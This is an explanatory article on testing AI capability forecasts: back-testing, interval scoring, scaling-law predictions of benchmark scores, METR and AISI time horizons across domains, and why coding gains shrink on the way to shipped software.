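Predicted benchmark scores also stay the same when the scale changes, as long as the forecaster converts the whole forecast to the new scale. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 1.5 in the original units, GPT-5, at 2.65, should score about 12%, and a model at 4.4 should score 65%. Converting all these values into index points, or into K, gives the same percentages. Anyone can check a predicted score by running the benchmark.

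Claims about the size of an improvement depend on the scale. Epoch AI's index has no natural zero, so it can't show that one model is twice as capable as another. The speed-up in 2024 also depends on the choice of unit. If each point above the score where the trend steepens were counted as about half a point, the trend would be a straight line. Epoch AI can therefore say that the index rose faster after 2024, but not that the underlying ability did.

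A forecaster who changes the scale and then draws a new straight line will get different forecast dates. For example, if one model scores 150 on the index and another scores 164 a year later, the table converts those scores to horizons of 2 and 14 hours. Extending a straight line through the index scores for another year gives 178, or 97 hours, while extending one through the hours gives 26 hours.

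## How is a forecasting method tested on results it has not seen?

A straight line fitted to index scores gave a forecast time horizon of 97 hours, while one fitted to the time horizons themselves gave 26 hours for the same date. A forecaster can choose between such methods by back-testing them on past results.

### The procedure

Before looking at any errors, the forecaster writes down the method, including which models count and how to score the predictions. Then:

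1. Pick a cut-off date and set aside every result from after it.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining data and forecast a fixed distance ahead, with an interval.
3. Score the forecast against the actual result.
4. Move the cut-off forward, refit and forecast again.
5. Average the scores, and do the same for one or two very simple methods.

The simple methods are called baselines. Two obvious ones are the zeroth-order forecast, which assumes no change, and a first-order forecast, which adds last year's gain again. On the invented benchmark from earlier, the best score rose from 12% to 20%, 25%, 40% and 50% at half-year intervals. With only five scores, a forecaster can fit a line to the first three and predict the fourth, then fit another to the first four and predict the fifth.

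| | Actual score | Line in log-odds | No change | Same rate as last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth score | 40% | 35.5% | 25% | 31.5% |
| Fifth score | 50% | 51.0% | 40% | 50% |
| Average error | | 2.8 points | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |

Any method that predicts growth will beat "no change" on a benchmark where scores keep rising, so the second baseline is the more important test. Here the line did better on one forecast and worse on the other, which is far too little evidence to prefer it.

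The choice of cut-offs and baselines matters in other fields too. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution forecasts, found that testing from a series of starting dates reversed the ranking of its methods. It also reports that a seasonal average can be a stronger simple baseline than "no change" for forecasts further ahead.

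### Scoring an interval

A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the outcome. Coverage alone rewards very wide intervals, and width alone rewards very narrow ones. The interval score combines the two:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Here α is the share of outcomes the interval is supposed to miss, so it is 0.1 for a 90% interval, and each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 to the interval's score. Lower scores are better. The table compares two 90% intervals for a benchmark score.

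| Outcome | Score of the interval 60–80 | Score of the interval 50–95 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 45 |
| 81 | 20 + 20 × 1 = 40 | 45 |
| 86 | 20 + 20 × 6 = 140 | 45 |

The factor of 20 gives forecasters a reason to report an honest 90% interval. Raising the top of the interval by one point adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome lies higher still. This lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than one in 20. Forecasters who want the lowest expected score will therefore put the top where they believe 5% of outcomes lie above it, and the bottom where they believe 5% lie below. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

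Forecasts of time horizons need to be scored in doublings, so that mistakes of the same proportion count equally. Suppose a forecaster gave an interval of 10 to 40 minutes for an early model whose time horizon was 80 minutes, and 10 to 40 hours for a later one whose time horizon was 80 hours. Both forecasts miss by the same proportion, but the second scores 60 times worse if both are measured in hours. Measured in doublings, each interval is 2 wide and misses by 1, so each scores 22. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast quantities, takes logarithms of its answers for the same reason.

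If a forecaster publishes several intervals, a weighted version scores them together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the one used for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, where each team gave a median and 11 intervals. With K intervals, the score is

(½ × error of the median + sum of (α/2) × interval score) / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast has a median of 70, a 50% interval of 65–75 and a 90% interval of 60–80. If the outcome is 86, the interval scores are 54 and 140, and the formula gives (8 + 13.5 + 7)/2.5, or 11.4. The result is in benchmark points, so readers can compare it with the 16-point error of the median alone.

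Two proper scores can still rank the same forecasts differently, mostly when every forecast was badly wrong. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, another has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread, and the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the outcome, ranks the first forecast higher because of its wider spread. The weighted interval score ranks the second higher because it was closer to the outcome. Since large misses are common in AI forecasting, the choice of score belongs in the plan the forecaster writes beforehand.

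All these scores need many forecasts before they mean much. Suppose we distrust a method if five or more of its 20 independent 90% intervals miss the outcome. A method whose intervals do contain the outcome 90% of the time will fail this test 4% of the time. One whose intervals contain it only 80% of the time will fail 37% of the time, so it will usually pass.

### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

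In 2023 David Owen of Epoch AI back-tested forecasts of benchmark scores based on compute. His study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, covers 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. He estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then calculated how much compute a model with the ideal balance of the two would need to reach that loss. He fitted S-curves relating scores to this adjusted compute, using only the models with less of it, and used the curves to predict the scores of the models with more.

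Owen's forecasts one order of magnitude ahead had an average error of 6 percentage points for total scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult language tasks. The error grew for forecasts further ahead. Scores on single tasks were much less regular. Owen could predict more than half of them with an error below 10%, but a minority had far larger errors, particularly multiple-choice tasks. His curves still did better on single tasks than a baseline that used each task's average score. They did worst when the smaller models had barely begun to make progress, because the early, flat part of an S-curve contains little information about where the steep part will start.

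Owen ordered the models by compute, not by date. A small model from 2023 could therefore help to "predict" a large one from 2022, although no forecaster in 2022 could have used it. The 6-point error also leaves out the difficulty of predicting when developers will have the compute. His forecast for BIG-Bench shows how much that could matter. He expected models to pass 80%, his figure for human level, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as much compute. If leading models' compute grew tenfold every two years, it would take 22 months to get from the first figure to the second.

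### Six ways to predict a benchmark

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ordered their models by release date and compared six methods. Two fitted an S-curve directly to benchmark scores, one using training compute and the other using release date. The other four fitted a straight line from compute or release date to a measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. The measure was either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

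The team divided 38 models into four groups of about equal size by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two to predict the third, and the first three to predict the fourth. They measured error only on frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored (or no smaller model, for forecasts based on compute). The table gives the root mean square error over six benchmarks, in percentage points. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count for more.

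| Measure in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute in both two-step versions, even though it was the worst of the four predictors in a separate test on all 38 models, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute. This is probably because developers release small, cheap models all the time, so release date is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's performance. The performance of the best model at each date changes more steadily.

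There are few frontier models, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be luck. The table of errors also doesn't include a baseline forecast of no change. For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo, because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating and many lacked the other figures.

### The forecasts for January 2026

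"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities", published in early 2025, forecast scores on three benchmarks of agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from security competitions) and RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches the human experts' reference result. It made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best published scaffolds on the first two benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

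The outcomes below come from Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey that included the same benchmarks. The first column has the best scores known at the end of 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffolds | Best at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
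| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

(The paper also gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified in one passage.)

The forecast for the best scaffolds was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. A forecast of no change would have missed by 9 and 47 points, respectively. The method was therefore much more accurate on Cybench, but the difference on SWE-bench Verified is small enough to be chance. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100% on SWE-bench Verified, which makes their forecast of 87% look less ambitious than it was. According to Epoch AI, all the models it had run on the benchmark had solved 87% of the problems between them, and 5 to 10% of the problems are probably flawed.

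The forecast for RE-Bench was the furthest off, with an actual gain more than four times the predicted one. The comparison is rough, because the team based its forecast on scores from lightly tuned agents, and the actual score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The team had expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The score passed 1 by the end of 2025, close to the early end of that interval. An interval nearly eight years wide is likely to contain the result, but it is too wide to be much help in planning.

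The record scores can't test the two forecasts for simple scaffolds. To test those, someone would have to run the January 2026 models with the team's own software, which allowed 50 messages and gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor.

The back-test's typical error was 9.5 points, smaller than the 16-point miss, but it tested easier forecasts. Its six benchmarks ask mostly for answers to set questions, while the real forecasts concerned agents working through long tasks. Some of its test windows lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts for January 2026 were made almost a year ahead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which deals with language models that make forecasts, also warns that success over short windows may not carry over to longer ones. The team gave the same warning about its own test, and expected its forecasts to be too low if reasoning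 models turned out to be a new source of progress.

### How much does the compute figure add?

A baseline can also show which part of a method accounts for its accuracy. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. They grouped thousands of open models into four periods up to March 2025 and fitted a curve for each period, meant to lie above 98% of models. Then they checked each curve against the next period's models.

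Their S-curve in compute missed the intended share by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute helps, but a reader who saw only the 2.2 would probably overestimate how much.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the 98% target. Because the curve is supposed to leave only 2% of models above it, an error of 2 points can mean that twice as many models beat the "attainable" score as intended. On hard mathematics problems, newer models beat the curve too often, most clearly in the earliest test. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that the periods had in common. Their test therefore shows how well a curve lasts from one quarter to the next, but it doesn't show whether the curve holds for models larger than any in the data.

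### Many forecasts, few surprises

Suppose a forecaster makes a one-year forecast every month for two years. That produces 24 scores, but neighbouring forecasts share 11 of their 12 months, and together the forecasts cover just under three years. If one unexpected jump in month 18 pushes every affected outcome out of its interval, 12 of the 24 forecasts miss. With 24 independent 90% intervals, the chance of at least 12 misses would be less than one in a million, but here all 12 misses come from the same event. A run of 24 hits in a quiet period is just as misleading, because it amounts to only two or three independent successes.

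Financial forecasters have the same problem with overlapping targets. *Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2026) leaves out the first day after each cut-off and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole trading days, which keeps connected forecasts together. A forecaster of AI could resample whole years in the same way, but the time-horizon data cover only seven years, which leaves little to resample.

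Adding benchmarks provides less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the results come from the same new models. If the forecast errors on six benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the six are worth 6/(1 + 5 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent tests. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for comparing two forecasting methods has no widely accepted version for such correlated series. Reports of a back-test should therefore give the number of separate periods and model generations it covers, as well as the number of forecasts.

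### Scores that nobody had yet

A back-test can accidentally use information from after its cut-off if the data have since been revised. METR publishes its original and revised time horizons as separate series on its website. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon in the original series rose from 5.4 to 138 minutes, doubling every 6.2 months. In the revised series it rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, doubling every 4.9 months. A forecaster who extended the line between those two models in late August 2025 would have predicted 3.8-fold growth over the next year. A back-test with the same cut-off but the revised figures would give 5.5-fold growth, and those figures reflect task changes that METR made in January 2026.

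Anything the forecaster calculates from the data must also use only results available at the cut-off. Pimpale and colleagues recomputed their principal component at each cut-off using only earlier models, and left out the benchmark they were trying to predict. But they sorted models by release date, so they may have included scores that were published after the cut-off.

Revisions can also change the outcome against which a forecast is scored. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them rely on live web pages, which can change. Epoch AI first recorded the best OSWorld score for the end of 2025 as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction meant that a forecast of 70% went from too high to too low. Costa treats a dated forecast as a claim about one version of a measurement system, so a back-test has to use that version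 for both the data before the cut-off and the results after it.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

If a forecaster tries several methods and reports only the error of the best one, that error will usually be too low. Suppose six methods all have a true typical error of 10 points, and chance moves each measured error up or down by about 2 points, independently, in a small test. The lowest of the six measured errors will then be 7.5 points on average. The methods of Pimpale and colleagues share data and assumptions, so chance affects them less independently, and the bias in their figures of 8.2 and 9.5 is probably smaller. A forecaster can avoid this bias by using the earlier cut-offs to choose a method and reporting its error only on the last one. Forecasting results that don't exist yet, as Pimpale and colleagues did for January 2026, avoids it completely.

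Benchmarks are also selected, and this selection is harder to undo. Back-tests need a long run of scores, so forecasters use benchmarks on which models improved visibly for years. This excludes benchmarks on which every model scored zero until one solved most of the tasks, because there is no curve to test. Owen's trouble with low-scoring models suggests that the methods do badly in these cases, so published errors probably understate how inaccurate the methods are.

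### When the process changes

None of these precautions helps with a kind of change that has no precedent in the data. For example, Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6 points a year until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by 14 points a year after that. One of the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.6. At the old rate, the record would have reached about 140 by mid-April 2025, but OpenAI's o3 scored 147 that month. The 7-point gap was more than a year's progress at the old rate. A careful back-test finished in August 2024 would have correctly shown that the old rate had worked well until then.

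A few tests without a break are weak evidence that breaks are rare. If a method goes through three independent one-year tests without one, the chance of a break in any given year could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten years without a break would lower that limit to 26%, but AI forecasters don't have ten comparable years.

Back-tests also can't distinguish between curves whose predictions differ only in the distant future. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss scored four curves on single results left out of the fit, while later results stayed in. This is a weaker test than a back-test because it measures how well a curve fills gaps. But even a one-year back-test wouldn't have settled much, since the three rising curves predict similar horizons for the next year or two.

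Repeated testing can reveal a break soon after it happens. Zhang and colleagues expect that after a new kind of training is introduced, too many models will be above the curve in the following period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months in simulations with moderate noise. More noise delayed detection considerably, and the same method often raised false alarms.

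Time horizon results in early 2026 suggested that AI capability was growing faster than the earlier trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post, calculates that the growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a record time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. At a doubling every seven months, going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 12 hours should have taken around eight months, but it took two and a half. The measurement is too uncertain for this one result to prove that the pace has changed.

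The outcome should fall above a well-calibrated 90% interval one time in 20. Two independent outcomes in a row would both fall above their intervals by chance once in 400 tries, so a forecaster who sees this has good reason to refit on recent data and widen the interval without waiting for a third miss.

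## Do forecasts hold for single tasks and for other domains?

In Owen's back-test, total scores were much easier to predict than scores on single tasks. A 2022 forum post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, argued that recent improvement on a task does not help predict how much the next model will improve on it.

### A correlation near zero

The post used published scores for families of models that differ in size. DeepMind's Gopher family included a small model, a middle one with 7 billion parameters and a largest one with 280 billion. For each task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, the post compared the gain from the small model to the middle one with the gain from the middle one to the largest. The correlation between the two gains was about zero, whereas it should be positive if some tasks are easier to improve on than others. It was also about zero for the subjects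 in MMLU and for the step from Gopher to DeepMind's later Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM, the first gain accounted for 4% of the variation in the second.

Several commenters blamed noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. The author answered that noise should make the correlation negative. If the middle model is lucky on a task, its first gain looks too large and its second too small. A simple model combines the two effects. Suppose true gains differ between tasks with standard deviation τ, each task gains the same amount at both steps, and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The correlation between the measured gains is then

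(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

The correlation is −0.5 when there are no true differences between tasks, zero when τ equals σ, and +0.5 when τ is twice σ. A correlation of zero is therefore compatible with real and lasting differences between tasks.

The two effects don't have to cancel exactly to be consistent with a measured correlation of zero. With about 60 tasks, that measurement has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.25 to 0.25, and any τ between 0.6 and 1.4 times σ gives a correlation in that range. The author thought it unlikely that the effects would cancel every time, but the comparisons share models and tasks, so a coincidence in one is likely to recur in the others.

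Another objection was that raw percentages distort gains. In this invented example, four tasks start from different levels but follow the same S-curve without noise, each gaining 2 in log-odds at every step.

| Task | Small model | Middle model | Large model | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7% | 4.7% | 26.9% | 4.1 | 22.1 |
| B | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 22.1 | 46.2 |
| C | 26.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 46.2 | 22.1 |
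| D | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 22.1 | 4.1 |

The correlation between the two columns of gains is −0.01, even though the curve predicts every score. Repeating the Gopher analysis in log-odds still showed no correlation, so the shape of the curve can't be the whole explanation. Noise probably matters more, because the smaller models scored close to chance on MMLU.

Even if the result is right, it concerns gains, not scores. If tasks gain 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6, adding 10 points to every task's last score gives a typical error of 6 points, compared with about 12 for a forecast of no change. According to the post's evidence, using a task's own last gain doesn't improve on this simple forecast when only three models are available.

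### When averages are easier to predict

Averaging helps because a forecast that is too high for one task can offset a forecast that is too low for another. If each of k tasks has a typical forecast error of σ, and the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

When each of 17 tasks has an error of 8 points, the error of their average is 1.9 points if the errors are independent and 4.7 points if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.3. At that correlation, adding more tasks would never bring the error of the average below 4.4 points.

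Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models on three collections of text and fitted a formula that relates the share of wrong answers to loss. They then predicted the results of models with 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that used about a twentieth of the compute. The table gives the gap between the predicted and actual share of wrong answers, as a percentage of the actual share.

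| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The 0.05% error must be partly luck. For a model that gets 40% of answers wrong, it equals 0.02 percentage points, which is far below the sampling error of most tests. The 2.9% error in the last row and the 3.6% error for a smaller model trained on much more text are better guides to the method's accuracy. Gadre and colleagues had also selected the 17 tasks because a small model could already do them noticeably better than chance. When they removed the largest model from the fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, so how well an average can be predicted depends on which models are in the fit.

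Bhagia and colleagues used their 16 small models to predict the accuracy of two larger models on eight single tasks. They first predicted the loss on each task's correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-curve. For four of the tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the predictions were within 2 points for both models. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and training data gave an average error of more than 30 points.

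They also found that a task was likely to be hard to predict if a small model's loss on it fluctuated a lot between the model's last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy. But most of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation is only about 0.3, based on the figures in the paper.

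A larger study gives better support for the idea. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks. Prediction errors tended to be larger where the model's scores fluctuated more late in training (correlation 0.65). TriviaQA and Jeopardy, two quizzes in which the model writes a short answer, were exceptions to the rule about averages, because they were easier to predict than some averages over many tasks.

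Their detailed results show that the forecasts did badly on mathematics and programming. The relative error was 46% for the average of six mathematics benchmarks and 29.5% for the average of four programming benchmarks, compared with 0.8% for the average of 19 knowledge benchmarks and 2.5% and 3.5% for two single quizzes, TriviaQA and Jeopardy. Small models can barely do the mathematics and programming tasks, so forecasts for these tasks have the same weakness, and averaging doesn't remove it.

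### A method tested on 66 tasks

All these methods assume a formula for the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network on public records of how models' scores changed during training. Given data from the first 20% of a new training run, including the model's accuracy so far and the probabilities it gives to individual words, the network predicts accuracy for the rest. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which had the advantage of using the model's actual later loss.

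The 66 tasks are less varied than they sound, because 57 of them are apparently subjects within a single benchmark, MMLU. The errors the study reports for ten benchmarks reproduce its overall figures if each MMLU subject is counted as a task. The table shows mean errors, in points, for the MMLU subjects and the other nine tasks separately.

| Method | 57 MMLU subjects | Nine other benchmarks | All 66 tasks |
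|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the task's average in the training records | 3.9 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Logistic law | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Neural network | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

On MMLU, the logistic law was barely more accurate than predicting a constant. The network did clearly better in both groups, which is a stronger result than the headline average. About 90% of its advantage came from learning from past accuracy instead of assuming a formula, and the rest came from the word-level probabilities.

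The team also withheld 13 randomly chosen tasks while training the network, and the network's error was slightly lower on these than on the others. About 11 of the 13 would be MMLU subjects, so the network had probably seen dozens of very similar tasks. The result shows that the network can handle a new subject in a familiar exam, but doesn't test it on a new domain.

The logistic laws had about four times as much error on models with different training data, sizes or designs as on reruns of familiar models. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, using formulas fitted to two sizes of Meta's Llama-2. The errors were at most about 3 points for a larger Llama-2 model. For models from other families they were mostly below 7 points, but one reached 26.

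The network's intervals contained 77.6% of the results, close to the intended 80%. However, Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers. Their forecasts also predict the later part of a training run that has already begun, so they don't show how well anyone could predict a model that a company will design two years from now.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Some scores stay near zero for several generations of models and then shoot up. The scoring rule alone can cause this. Suppose an answer has n parts and counts only if every part is right. If the model gets each part right independently with probability p, the score is pⁿ. Gadre and colleagues cite a similar argument to explain why exact-match scores may be hard to predict.

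In the next table, the model's loss on each part halves with every generation, which is about as steady as progress can be.

| Generation | Each part right | All 10 parts right | All 30 parts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 84% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 92% | 42% | 7% |
| 5 | 96% | 65% | 27% |
| 6 | 98% | 81% | 52% |

A forecaster who had only the 30-part scores up to generation 3 would see no progress to extrapolate, even though the scores for single parts improve from the start.

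Heineman and colleagues tried a smoother metric called bits per byte. It measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the relative error of the forecast fell from 38.6% for exact answers to 5.9% for bits per byte. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it fell from 23.6% to 1.0%. The new metric reduced the error on 73% of the benchmarks, but on Jeopardy the error rose from 3.5% to 18.6%.

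These reductions overstate the benefit for anyone who wants to know how many problems a model will solve. The forecaster still has to convert a forecast of bits per byte into a number of correct answers, and the conversion magnifies errors. If a forecaster predicts 97% accuracy per part and the truth is 98%, the forecast for a 30-part answer is 40% instead of 55%. The jump is also real for the user, who may have no use for a program that is 96% correct. The smooth metric is best for detecting progress, and the forecaster should test the conversion separately on past models.

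Long tasks may work in the same way, because an agent has to get through many steps. METR mentions Toby Ord's suggestion that success falls exponentially with task length, as it would if the risk of failure per minute were constant and the same on every task. Under that model, the 80% horizon would always be 32% of the 50% horizon. It was about 10% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the model doesn't fit METR's results.

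### Time horizons outside software

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In 2025, METR used nine existing benchmarks to check whether time horizons behaved similarly in other domains, and added data on Tesla's self-driving system.

| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
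| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | measured by another method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

For many benchmarks METR had only a model's total score, so it assumed the average slope from its own suite (a drop of about 0.6 in the log-odds of success each time task length doubles) and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. The resulting estimate can be far off when the score is close to the maximum. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have equal numbers of tasks that last 1, 10 and 100 minutes.

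| Total score | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 | Horizon if the slope is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 5.9 hours | 2.8 hours |

The same rise in the score means about four doublings with one slope and three with the other. METR saw this effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6 and the rough method overestimated how fast horizons grew.

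Time horizons are not a useful measure of performance on video questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, mostly because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job was unrelated to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR recommends reporting plain scores in such cases.

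METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates differ so much that using one domain's rate to forecast another can produce large errors. Horizons doubled about four times a year on a mock mathematics contest, about three times a year on METR's own tasks, and 0.6 times a year for self-driving. A forecaster who had only the first two rates might predict their average, 3.5 doublings a year, for self-driving. After three years that forecast would be too high by 8.7 doublings, or a factor of about 400.

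A domain that is behind can also catch up quickly. In March 2025, METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the leading domains. People completed 72.4% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, and by the end of 2025 the best AI score was 72.6%. The two scores are only roughly comparable because most of the tasks changed in between. Still, the early gap in horizons was a poor predictor of how soon scores would approach the human level. One possible reason is that many failures had a single cause. The OSWorld paper had attributed 75% of them to inaccurate mouse clicks.

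### Two trends for cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes its own time-horizon estimates for cybersecurity tasks, in which models have to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a November 2025 estimate that horizons doubled every 8 months, which the institute revised in February 2026 to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends substantially.

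AISI uses the 80% horizon, which it put at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a year of growth, that horizon would reach 45 minutes at the November rate and 94 minutes at the February rate. AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single past model therefore determined the slope, but this range isn't a prediction interval, and the next two models were far above the trend line.

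It's hard to say how far above, because the test had too few difficult tasks. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit keeps results comparable over time but makes them understate what the models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

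AISI notes that its cybersecurity estimate of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software results. Because the two agree, an error specific to one task suite is less likely. The agreement is weak evidence about less similar domains, since cybersecurity and programming use related skills and both estimates depend on models from many of the same companies.

### Tasks that benchmarks leave out

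The most obvious shortage is of long tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where METR then had only 14 tasks. With 14 independent tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. METR has since enlarged its suite, but AISI's six long tasks show that the problem recurs as models improve.

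Benchmarks also contain few messy tasks. A benchmark task usually comes with complete instructions, while an employee often has to know the history of a project or work out what the customer wants. METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or an outside contractor with little background knowledge. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

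Benchmarks include almost no work with other people. METR says that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it studied hardly test the main skills of either. Tasks that need a human judge are scarce because they cost more to grade.

These gaps probably make forecasts too early. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can easily score, and developers can most easily train their models on those same tasks, so METR expects benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same field. It doesn't know whether the difference is a constant factor, which would delay a forecast by a fixed time, or a difference in growth rates, which would make the error larger every year. If a job needs many skills, the date of full automation also depends on the skill that AI acquires last.

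### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from AI reaches the finished product. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

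The gains were smaller at later stages of production. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise in coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but downloads and reviews didn't rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks, such as work that people still have to do before a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. In the formula economists usually use for this, with equal weights chosen here for illustration,

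output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work that AI speeds up and H is the human work, and both start at 1. The elasticity is 0.25, so the exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8, a gain of 180%, output rises by 24%. Even an infinite A would raise output by only 26%. A forecaster could therefore predict coding ability perfectly and still be far too optimistic about releases.

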